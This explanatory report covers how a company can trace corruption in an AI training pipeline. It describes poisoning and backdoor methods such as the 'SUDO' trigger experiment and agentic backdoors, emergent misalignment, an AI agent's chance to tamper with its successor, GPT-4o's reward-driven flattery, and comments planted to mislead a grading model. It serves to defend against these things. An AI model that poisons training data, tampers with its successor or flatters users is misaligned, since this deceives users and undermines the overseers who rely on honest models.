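# How a large company can tell an outside attack from an internal failure when its AI training pipeline is corrupted

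## Training pipelines, who can change them, and the possible causes of corruption

An AI model such as a chatbot or a coding assistant learns most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by its developers. Its training pipeline is the chain of steps, data stores and code that turns collected data into a trained model. Corruption is any change to the pipeline's data, code or settings, intentional or not, that makes the model behave wrongly. A company that discovers corruption has to repair the model and find out whether the cause was an outside attack, sabotage by an employee, or an internal mistake or malfunction.

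Tracing the cause of corruption in a training pipeline is harder than tracing a fault in ordinary software. An engineer can read a malicious line of code in a program, but the effect of bad training data is spread across the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity*, a study of how to protect AI systems from hidden tampering, that poisoned examples can bias a model while leaving "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". Most of the evidence about the cause is therefore outside the model, in the provenance records, which show where each piece of data or code came from and what was done to it.

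### From collected text to a finished model

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge general collection of text by predicting what comes next. In post-training, developers train it further on smaller, chosen data to shape its behaviour, for instance to follow instructions or write good code. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model whose training data was published. Its developers pretrained it on 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion, then trained it on a further 100 billion, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, before post-training began.

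Data goes through a good deal of routine processing between collection and training. In the system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic lists deduplication (removing repeated text) and classification among its cleaning methods. It also says that it takes "snapshots" of the model, also called checkpoints, at various points during training.

An invented case, fictitious in its company and all its figures, shows the steps in more detail. A large company has a coding assistant, which it post-trained on 2,000,000 code examples. The examples went through eight stages, and the company saved 32 checkpoints during training. The assistant now writes insecure code whenever a certain comment appears. (A comment is a note in a program for human readers, which the computer ignores.)

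| Stage | What happens | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | A job copies code from public sites and from suppliers | Anyone who publishes code; suppliers; staff who choose the sources |
| Raw store | The company keeps the copies as they arrived | Staff and automated jobs with permission to write there |
| Deduplicate | A script removes repeated examples | Engineers who maintain the script; the job that runs it |
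| Filter | A script discards examples that break quality or safety rules | Engineers who write the rules; the job that runs them |
| Label | People or models attach a judgement to each example, such as a quality grade | Contractors, staff, AI models |
| Merge | A job combines the sources into one training set | Engineers, automated jobs, AI agents |
| Tokenise | A script cuts the text into tokens | Engineers; the job that runs it |
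| Train | The model learns from the tokens | Staff who control the settings or can replace a checkpoint |

### Who can reach each step

The public can reach the first stage without breaking into anything. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) describes how an attacker can publish a repository of bad code, propose changes to a popular project or post snippets on a programming forum. The attacker can also inflate a repository's stars and copies to make others more likely to adopt it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text injected into public discussions also shifts the answers of models trained on them.

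Many other people and organizations also contribute training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public collections such as Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages) and the code-sharing site GitHub, along with pages from the company's own crawler and private datasets from third parties. It also lists chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, data from employees' use of internal models, and AI-generated text. For post-training work such as choosing the better of two answers, Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms.

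Inside the company, engineers write the scripts, choose the sources and set the rules. Automated jobs do most of the handling, and they commonly log in through a service account, which belongs to no one person and may be shared by several. A log entry under such an account shows which job ran but not who started it. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, also do some of the work. Banerjee and Aarne observe that AI companies already use their models for coding and want them to automate research, which would give a misbehaving model many chances to tamper with its successor.

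Someone with enough access could train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the real one without touching the company's training data. The company can detect the swap if it has recorded a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that an outsider can poison pretraining data by posting on the public web, but cannot control whether the material survives the filters or has the intended effect. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it generally requires inside access. They note exceptions: some post-training data is public, and attackers can give a "thumbs up" to bad answers that a company later trains on. For the invented assistant, the general need for inside access is only weak evidence that the corruption came from inside, because its post-training set includes code from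 public sites and the fault could also date from pretraining.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means deliberately putting harmful examples into the data a model learns from. It can create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. In the invented case, the comment acts as a trigger.

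Researchers used to assume that planting a backdoor in a model required poisoning a certain percentage of its training data. This made large models look safe, since even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount to plant. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in the largest experiment of its kind up to then. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and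 ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Every poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. To measure the effect, the researchers had the models continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

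The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, but this difference hardly affected the result. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned (trained further) existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate.

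On this evidence, one person could write enough poisoned examples in an afternoon, and a company would struggle to notice them by reading samples. If 250 of the 2,000,000 examples in the invented case were bad, or one in 8,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have about a 12% chance of seeing any of them.

The figure of 250 needs some care because gibberish is simple to teach. Anthropic says in its account of the experiment that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for backdoors in code, which earlier work had found harder to create. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, but a later experiment suggests that some do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used poisoned pretraining data alone to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's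 command. The backdoor survived clean post-training, and ordinary capability tests did not reveal it.

The effect of bad examples can also depend on the clean examples mixed with them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second model trained only on those lists never answered in German. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. They attribute this to contrast with the clean examples, which lack the name and so make it stand out as a sign of the odd behaviour. An investigator doing traceback, which means working from a model's bad output to the training examples that caused it, may therefore wrongly clear a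 suspicious batch by testing it alone.

### Six explanations

Six explanations cover the ways a pipeline can become corrupt. The last three are internal failures, meaning causes inside the company.

| Explanation | Point of access | Is intent present? | Outside or inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public data | Websites, code repositories and forums that the company collects from | Yes | Outside |
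| Intrusion | The company's own systems, through a stolen login or a security flaw | Yes | Outside |
| A supplier's fault or compromise | Data, labels, software or models that the company buys or downloads | Sometimes: the supplier may have slipped, or someone may have attacked it | Outside |
| Insider sabotage | Legitimate access to data, code or settings | Yes | Inside |
| Internal error | The same legitimate access, in the course of ordinary work | No | Inside |
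| Action by an AI agent | Permissions that the company gave the agent | Usually no human intent | Inside |

All six causes are consistent with the invented case as described. A trigger suggests an attack, but it can also arise by accident. Suppose a supplier's dataset contained programming lessons that show insecure code on purpose, each with the same warning comment at the top. If an engineer then broke the filter that should have removed them, the assistant could learn to write insecure code after that comment. The same could happen if an AI agent was told to produce more examples and copied one bad template many times.

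A model may look corrupted even though nobody changed the pipeline. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural" backdoors that arise when a model learns a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines the same weakness in code models after normal training. Such a model is flawed but not corrupted, so the company needs to rule out this possibility before it looks for a culprit.

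The division between outside and inside is also less firm than it looks in the table. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and it counts unintentional harm as well as intentional. For investigating a training pipeline, it works better to limit the term to people with legitimate access to the company's systems, including contractors. A labelling contractor with a login is then an insider, while a firm that only delivers files is a supplier.

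Stolen logins make it hardest to tell an outside attack from an internal failure. An intruder who uses an engineer's password leaves the engineer's name in the logs, and an expert quoted by Security Magazine calls it "incredibly difficult" to tell malice, a simple mistake and a compromised account apart when someone uses legitimate credentials. An outsider can also recruit an employee, who then carries out the outsider's plan under their own login, so the sabotage is both internal and external. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* calls this a collusive threat, in which insiders work with an outside party, often criminals who recruited them.

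An employee who knows which sites the company collects from, and what its filters let through, could also attack from outside by posting poisoned code from home under a false name. The logs would show an ordinary download from a public site. No real case of this seems to be public, but Banerjee and Aarne open their study with a fictional attack that does the reverse. Foreign agents steal the logins of pretraining engineers, use them to study the company's filters, and then flood public repositories with code that will pass those filters. An investigator who stopped at the public repository would find the point of entry but miss the break-in. It helps to separate three questions that the word "attack" combines: where the change entered, who made it, and what that person intended.

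The company's response depends on the cause. If someone poisoned a public repository, engineers can drop that source, and the company may need to warn others that collected the same code. If an intruder still has a working login, retraining on clean data achieves little, because the intruder can corrupt the new run too. If the saboteur is an employee, they may be in the meetings where colleagues discuss the evidence. If a script was broken, engineers need to fix it, and unfairly blaming the engineer who ran it could end a career. The cause also affects the company's legal duties and its claims against others, though the law is not always settled. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has yet considered whether the main US computer-crime statute applies to employees who corrupt a model through access they legitimately had.

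## Confirming that the pipeline was corrupted, and saving the evidence

Before a company looks for a culprit, it has to confirm that the pipeline was corrupted, because a training run that goes exactly as planned can still produce a bad model. It can do this by checking whether the data, code and settings used in the run were what the responsible staff intended. If they were, the fault lies in the design.

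A company that assumes an attack from the start will often be wrong. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents reported between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. The real share of attacks is probably higher than 5%, because those incidents predate today's chatbots and well-hidden attacks rarely make the news.

### Testing with and without the suspected trigger

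In the invented case, engineers have the assistant complete 500 coding tasks, each with and without the suspicious comment. They then give the previous release the same tasks with the comment.

| Model | Comment in the prompt? | Insecure outputs |
|---|---|---|
| New release | Yes | 430 of 500 (86%) |
| New release | No | 3 of 500 (0.6%) |
| Previous release | Yes | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

The comment clearly triggers the insecure code, since the new release received identical tasks with and without it. The new release has also learned something that the previous one had not, because the previous release almost never wrote insecure code, even with the comment. This comparison is needed because a comment such as "quick demo, skip the security checks" might lead any obedient model to write insecure code, corrupted or not. The difference between the previous release's 3 and 2 insecure outputs is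 not meaningful, because a model with a true rate of 0.5% would produce two or three in 500 on average.

The engineers should also vary the comment by rewording it, changing one word or replacing it with an unrelated remark. If only the exact wording works, the model has learned a particular string, which the engineers can search for in the training data. If anything on the same subject works, the model has learned a broader association, and a search for the string may find nothing.

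A clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, one of which, such as a particular customer's name, would never occur in the developer's own tests. The rate of 3 in 500 therefore cannot show that the assistant is safe whenever the comment is absent. In their fictional attack, the flaws in the poisoned model's code also stay within the normal range for AI-written code, which makes them very hard to detect by counting. If a model normally writes vulnerable code 19% of the time and an attack raises this to 20%, the company would need about 25,000 outputs from each model to see the difference reliably.

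### Ruling out faults in serving the model

Users reach a model through a service, which includes the machines that run the model, the software that picks each word, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation). A fault in any of these can make the model seem worse even if its weights are unchanged.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first. After a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers, that share reached 16% in the worst hour. The second made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates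 programs into instructions for a chip, and sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word.

These faults were hard to recognise. Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, the company's evaluations did not detect the problem, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Users who were routed to the wrong server also tended to keep being sent there, so an investigator who saw only the complaints might have suspected that somebody was targeting particular users.

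A coding assistant can get worse with no change to the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its coding assistant, to three changes to the product: a system prompt instruction to write less, a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers, and a bug in a caching feature. The company's API was not affected. If a fault appears in one product but not when developers call the same model directly, the weights are probably sound.

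The company in the invented case can load the released checkpoint on separate machines, without the product's system prompt, and repeat the 500 tasks. If the assistant still writes insecure code after the comment, the fault is in the weights. Engineers should also check that the hash of the weights on the live servers matches that of the checkpoint the company approved for release, to rule out a swapped model.

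### Looking for sudden changes during training

While a model trains, engineers track its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training data. The loss should fall fairly smoothly. A sudden jump can mean that a damaged file reached the model or that somebody changed a setting, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. It can also mean that the checkpoint was swapped, because a different model will rarely have the same loss as the one that was saved.

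A smooth training loss curve is weak evidence that the pipeline wasn't corrupted. If only one training example in 8,000 were bad, the average loss would barely move. The loss can even improve while the model gets worse. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on narrow sets of bad material, such as risky financial advice. In most cases, the lower the training loss fell, the more harmful the models' answers to unrelated questions became.

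Checkpoints are more informative because engineers can run the trigger test on each one. Testing all 32 takes 16,000 outputs. Engineers can find the first bad checkpoint in five rounds by testing the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This shortcut assumes the behaviour stays once the model has learned it. Later clean training can weaken some bad behaviour, so testing every checkpoint is safer, and it takes little compute next to a training run. If even the first checkpoint reacts to the comment, the cause probably lies before post-training. If the behaviour appears suddenly at a later checkpoint, the engineers know which stretch of training to examine for the responsible files.

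### Bad behaviour without tampering

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

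OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to the company's own training signals. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this score, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had already said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

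The update had also done well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched anyway. OpenAI had chosen to make every change, so by its account the cause was poor design rather than interference with the pipeline. But outsiders can cast such votes too, so a company that sees a similar shift should check who voted before it blames the weighting.

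An innocent cause can also produce something very like a trigger. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and which worked through a system prompt, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. By those figures, a Nerdy response was nearly 80 times as likely as any other to mention goblins. The cause was a reward that was meant to encourage a playful style but unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures.

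The case of DeepSeek-R1 is less settled. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this model with open weights in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote less secure code when its prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 variations of the system prompt, and ran every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all. A variation might add the irrelevant detail that the code was "for an industrial control system based in Tibet".

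With no such wording, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompts mentioned the Tibetan control system, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. Each variation had only 250 prompts, so the rise is about 20 extra insecure answers, and among 121 variations a few would differ noticeably by chance. But CrowdStrike says that several differences were statistically significant, and mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) all led to less secure code. The language model that graded the answers agreed with a human grader 91% of the time on a sample of 85. That is accurate enough to measure rates of 19% and 27%, but the model could easily miss or wrongly flag a handful of cases in 500.

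CrowdStrike ran the raw model outside DeepSeek's app and online service, so filters there cannot explain the result. It did not conclude that the model had a deliberate backdoor. It said it lacked the information to assess the cause, and it thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training to meet them may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things. Those associations might then have affected its code. An outsider cannot test this explanation without the training data. DeepSeek could test it, and the invented company could test a similar explanation for its own model.

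### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike's suggestion relies on an effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material.

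Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect without code, by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect. Inside the models, the researchers found a pattern of activity they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour, so the model seems to learn a generally bad character as well as the specific behaviour it was trained on.

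Such material can enter a training set through carelessness. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public site. Even the answers with the most votes caused broad misbehaviour, though those with the fewest did more harm. Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect with human-written data, mainly in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

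The amount of bad data poorly predicts the harm. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found that misbehaviour appeared when about 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice, and 75% for code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a bad dataset made as many as 60% of answers misaligned, while a different 5% made only 20% misaligned. Ordinary tests can also miss the early stage of misalignment. When 5% of the data was bad, the toxic persona pattern rose while the misalignment score was still 0%. A company with the tools to measure such patterns can compare its new release with the previous one.

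For the invented assistant, the engineers should ask ordinary questions unrelated to code, with and without the comment. If the answers turn malicious when the comment is there, the model may have learned to link the comment with a generally bad character, and the training examples that caused this may not contain any code. That would count somewhat against the harmless explanation that a broken filter let programming lessons through, because insecure code presented as teaching did not have this effect. It would not prove an attack, because Wang and colleagues list poor data and weak supervision, as well as deliberate poisoning, as ways the effect could arise in practice. Malicious answers from a model are also not evidence that the people who trained it meant harm.

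### What to save, and in what order

Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, as Brennen notes, and much of the evidence will not last that long. The contents of a machine's memory and temporary disks go first, often as soon as a job ends. Next to go are detailed access logs, which many companies keep for only weeks or months, and the intermediate files that each new run overwrites. Clean-up scripts then delete older checkpoints. Code history and the released weights usually last longest. An attacker can also delete public pages at any time, so the company's own raw copy may be the only one left.

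Some evidence never existed. Amazon Web Services (2026) says its customers lack logs of prompts and answers, histories of model versions and records of who accessed training data, and that what they did not collect beforehand cannot be recovered. For the rest, the order should follow the rate of loss:

1. Stop the automatic deletion of logs, temporary files, intermediate data and checkpoints. This takes minutes and buys time for everything else. Lawyers may need to approve it where privacy rules require the company to delete user data.
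2. Copy the data as it stood after each stage of the pipeline, from the raw store to the tokenised files. The merged set of 2,000,000 examples is not enough, because it cannot show at which stage a bad example appeared.
3. Copy all 32 checkpoints and the previous release. For a model of 70 billion weights at two bytes each, 32 checkpoints take about 4.5 terabytes, or several times more with the extra data needed to resume training.
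4. Copy the job settings, the exact code versions and the random seeds, which are the numbers that fix how a run shuffles its data. With these, engineers can reconstruct which examples the model saw and when. A rerun may still differ slightly, because chips round numbers differently.
5. Record a hash of every copy and store the list where nobody who works on the pipeline can change it.

Hashes made when the company copied the evidence cannot show that the originals were intact at that point, so investigators should compare them with any hashes recorded during training. Investigators also need a chain of custody, which is a record of who held each copy and when. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) recommends keeping this record. It also recommends keeping a model's raw outputs, since the same prompt will not always produce the same answer again.

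Only a handful of people should know about the investigation at this stage, because whoever caused the corruption may be able to delete the evidence. Administrators can see changes to log retention, so it is better to change it on many systems at once, as a routine measure, than on the suspect stores alone. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI tools used to analyse evidence and suggests running those tools in isolation. The company should not use its own coding assistant for this analysis.

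### Watching an intruder or cutting them off

If an intruder may still have access, the company has to choose between watching them and shutting them out, which Brennen calls "surveillance vs. interdiction". Watching may reveal which accounts the intruder controls and what they want. Closing one account warns them, and they may return through another that nobody has found. But as long as they have access, they can corrupt the next training run, steal data or destroy logs.

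The choice is easier if the company treats the assistant and the pipeline separately. Users are at risk every day that the assistant writes insecure code, so the company should save the faulty version and its recent outputs, then restore the previous release. Companies roll back models for many reasons, so an attacker would learn little from the rollback. The company should record the exact time of the rollback and of any change to the system prompt, because answers given afterward are not evidence about the faulty model.

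The company can pause new training runs and make the data stores read-only while still logging every attempt to use them. This limits the damage and lets investigators keep watching for suspicious activity. The company should also pause models already in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of the goblins, and it showed the same habit.

Once the copies are safe, the company has much less reason to leave an intruder in place, because the intruder can no longer reach the evidence of what they did. Watching for a few more days may make sense if investigators have found one stolen login and suspect others. But if the intruder can still change training data or access customers' information, the company should cut them off at once, even though it may learn less about them.

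## Finding the training data or code behind the behaviour

Once the company knows that the fault is in the assistant's weights, engineers have to find which of the 2,000,000 training examples, or which piece of code, put it there. Published traceback methods differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some remove a group of examples and check whether the bad behaviour goes away, which tests whether those examples caused it. Others look for examples that resemble the bad output, which is easier but can turn up examples that had no effect on the model.

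### Checkpoints and text searches

The company can find when the behaviour first appeared by doing a binary search through the checkpoints. If it saved all 32 at even intervals during a single pass through the data, 62,500 examples lie between one checkpoint and the next. If the run also used one source after another, the examples between the last good checkpoint and the first bad one may come from only one or two sources, which narrows the search a great deal.

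Most companies shuffle their training examples, which scatters any bad ones across the whole run. The behaviour appears once the model has seen enough of them, so the examples that caused it may be anywhere before the first bad checkpoint, and more bad examples come after it. The last good checkpoint is still a useful starting point for later experiments.

The engineers should next run a plain text search for the trigger comment, which takes minutes. They should search the tokenised files, converted back into text, as well as the merged set, because the model was trained on the tokenised files. The search will also return files in which safe code follows the comment.

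### Removing groups of examples

A single bad example usually has little effect on a model, and nobody can test every combination of 2,000,000 examples. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, got round this by testing examples in large groups. Their method, which they first described in *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks* (2021), starts from one confirmed error and discards innocent examples until only the guilty ones remain:

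1. It estimates, for each training example, how the model's weights would differ if the model had not learned from that example.
2. It sorts the examples into two clusters by these estimates. Poisoned examples tend to land together, because they all teach the model the same thing.
3. It makes the model "unlearn" one cluster through a short burst of extra training, which costs much less than retraining from scratch, and then repeats the input that caused the error.
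4. If the model is at least as confident in its wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent. The method discards it, splits the rest and starts again.

In one test on an image classifier with a backdoor, the loss on the attacker's chosen wrong answer was 0.09, which means the model gave that answer with high confidence. Unlearning a cluster of clean training data lowered the loss to 0.02, while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91. The method needed only three or four rounds for most backdoors.

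Shan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and a malware detector with up to 2.6 million training examples. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned ones (its recall). The largest dataset took about three and a half hours on one graphics chip. Influence functions, an older technique that estimates the effect of each example separately, had precision and recall below 69% on a small image set and had not finished on a larger one after 15 days.

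The method assumes that the company has the model, all the training data and the exact input that caused the error. It also assumes that the attacker could change some of the data but nothing else in the pipeline, so it does not cover an insider who edited the training code. Unlike a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, a coding assistant writes text of any length. When other researchers later applied the method to code models, in the CodeTracer tests described below, it missed between 17% and 89% of the planted files. The researchers explain that attackers write backdoored code to look ordinary, so it does not form a separate cluster.

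### Comparing gradients and internal activity

For each training example, the training software computes a gradient, which lists how far and in which direction each weight should move to make the example's answer more likely. If a training example and a bad output have similar gradients, learning the example probably pushed the model towards that output. Companies rarely store gradients because they take up too much space. A company can recompute them from saved checkpoints, though this used to be too slow for large datasets.

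*Follow the Gradient* reports a much faster version, which computes gradients only for the model's last four blocks of layers. Using a small stand-in model with 600 million weights, it processed 939,343 post-training examples in about an hour on eight chips. At that speed, the invented company's 2,000,000 examples would take a little over two hours.

Its accuracy is less impressive. The researchers scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matched secure ones by how similar each example's gradient was to those of harmful answers from models trained on the insecure code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for one model and 60.4% for another, where guessing would give 50%. Even at 86.5%, the average bad example in the invented company's data would have about 270,000 clean ones ranked above it. Such scores may show that one source is worse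 than another, but they cannot identify single files.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that a gradient spreads the effect of one example too thinly over billions of weights. Their method, RepT, uses the model's internal activity instead. For each training example and for the bad output, it records the activity at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request, and how the activity at the first token of the answer would have to change to produce that answer. It then ranks the training examples by how closely their records match those of the bad output.

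The researchers tested RepT on three models of 7 or 8 billion weights, each trained on 5,000 examples. They had poisoned 250 of the examples by putting the letters "TY" at the front of the request and changing the sentiment of the answer. At least 99.7% of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned. For six older gradient methods, the figure was at most 7.7%, and picking at random would give 5%. On a related task with a 7-billion-weight model, RepT took 26 minutes, while the only two gradient methods that finished took 140 and 193 hours.

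These results may not carry over to the invented case. The researchers poisoned 5% of the data, and a real attacker may need far less. They also knew where to stop reading the ranking because they knew there were 250 poisoned examples, but an investigator would not know how many there were. RepT looks at the start of the answer, while an insecure line may come near the end of a long file, and Li and colleagues did not test RepT on code.

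### A real case with no attacker

Most traceback experiments use poison that the researchers planted themselves. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers had published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. The finished model refused harmful requests, but it sometimes complied with them when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words" (about 7% of the time in one example). The checkpoint from just before the last stage of post-training refused either way.

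In that last stage, the model had learned from 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Xiao and Aranguri measured how the earlier checkpoint's internal activity changed from reading the old refusal to reading the new, harmful answer. They measured the same change from the worse to the better answer in every pair, and ranked the pairs by how well the two changes matched. Deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining from the earlier checkpoint cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping which answer was marked as better in those pairs, then retraining in the same way, cut them by 78%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, against $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that read and judged them, and both alternatives reduced the behaviour less.

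The cause was faulty grading. GPT-4o had scored answers written by a pool of 20 models, and in some pairs it gave the higher score to an answer that complied with a harmful request. The developers of OLMo 2 had therefore trained a trigger into their model by accident. The retraining is strong evidence that the 30,000 pairs together caused the behaviour, though many of them were probably harmless.

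### CodeTracer

The published method closest to the invented case is CodeTracer, which Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, built to trace insecure suggestions from code models. It needs the post-training data and one reported bad output with its prompt, but no gradients. It assumes that the report is honest and that the pretrained model was clean. It works in three stages:

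1. A language model reads the bad output and writes a "fingerprint" of it. The fingerprint names the type of flaw, reduces the code to a standard form, lists disguises that an attacker might use, and quotes the insecure snippet.
2. A second, smaller model converts the snippet and every function in the training data into lists of numbers that reflect what the code does. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files whose best-matching function is closest to the snippet.
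3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether the file shows the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues added planted files to 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub, using 20 for most attacks and 140 for an attack that spreads its code over several variants. They used eight attacks and three flaws: filling in web pages from unchecked templates, switching off the check that a server is genuine, and opening a server to every network. Some attacks hid the insecure code in comments, encoded the name of a software library or replaced a key word with random text, so that a search for the insecure line would miss it. Twenty planted files made the models write the attacker's code in 35% to 89% of tests.

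CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. It took about 47 seconds and cost about 33 cents per reported output. When the researchers removed the flagged files, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

The ten other traceback methods tested missed between 17% and 100% of the planted files, and usually more than half. One of them, which gave the language model all the candidate files in a single prompt, missed at least 86%. The comparison somewhat favours CodeTracer, because most of the other methods were designed for different problems, such as finding which document misled a chatbot or which agent in a team made a mistake. But CodeQL, a standard tool that scans code for security flaws, also missed between 47% and 100% of the planted files in the template tests.

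Gao and colleagues also attacked their own tool, CodeTracer. It missed 5% of the planted files when they padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code, and 2% when they added comments telling the language model that the nearby code was only a test and needed no analysis. On a larger set of 8 million clean files, it missed at most 2%.

### Why most flagged files can be innocent

In one of these tests, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. That is an error rate of 0.05%, which sounds excellent. But there were only 20 planted files to find, and it found nearly all of them:

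share of flagged files that are guilty = 20 ÷ (20 + 40) = about one third

CodeTracer rarely flags a clean file, but it checks so many of them that its mistakes can outnumber its correct results. In the tests with 20 planted files, it flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones, so about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were planted. In the tests with 140 planted files, it flagged a similar number of clean ones, but 72% to 83% of the flagged files were planted. An investigator does not know how many files an attacker planted, so cannot tell in advance how far to trust the list of flagged files.

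In the invented case, the tool flags 300 files and manual review confirms 120. The other 180 clean files are 0.009% of the training set, so the tool wrongly flagged fewer than one clean file in 10,000, but they make up 60% of the files it flagged.

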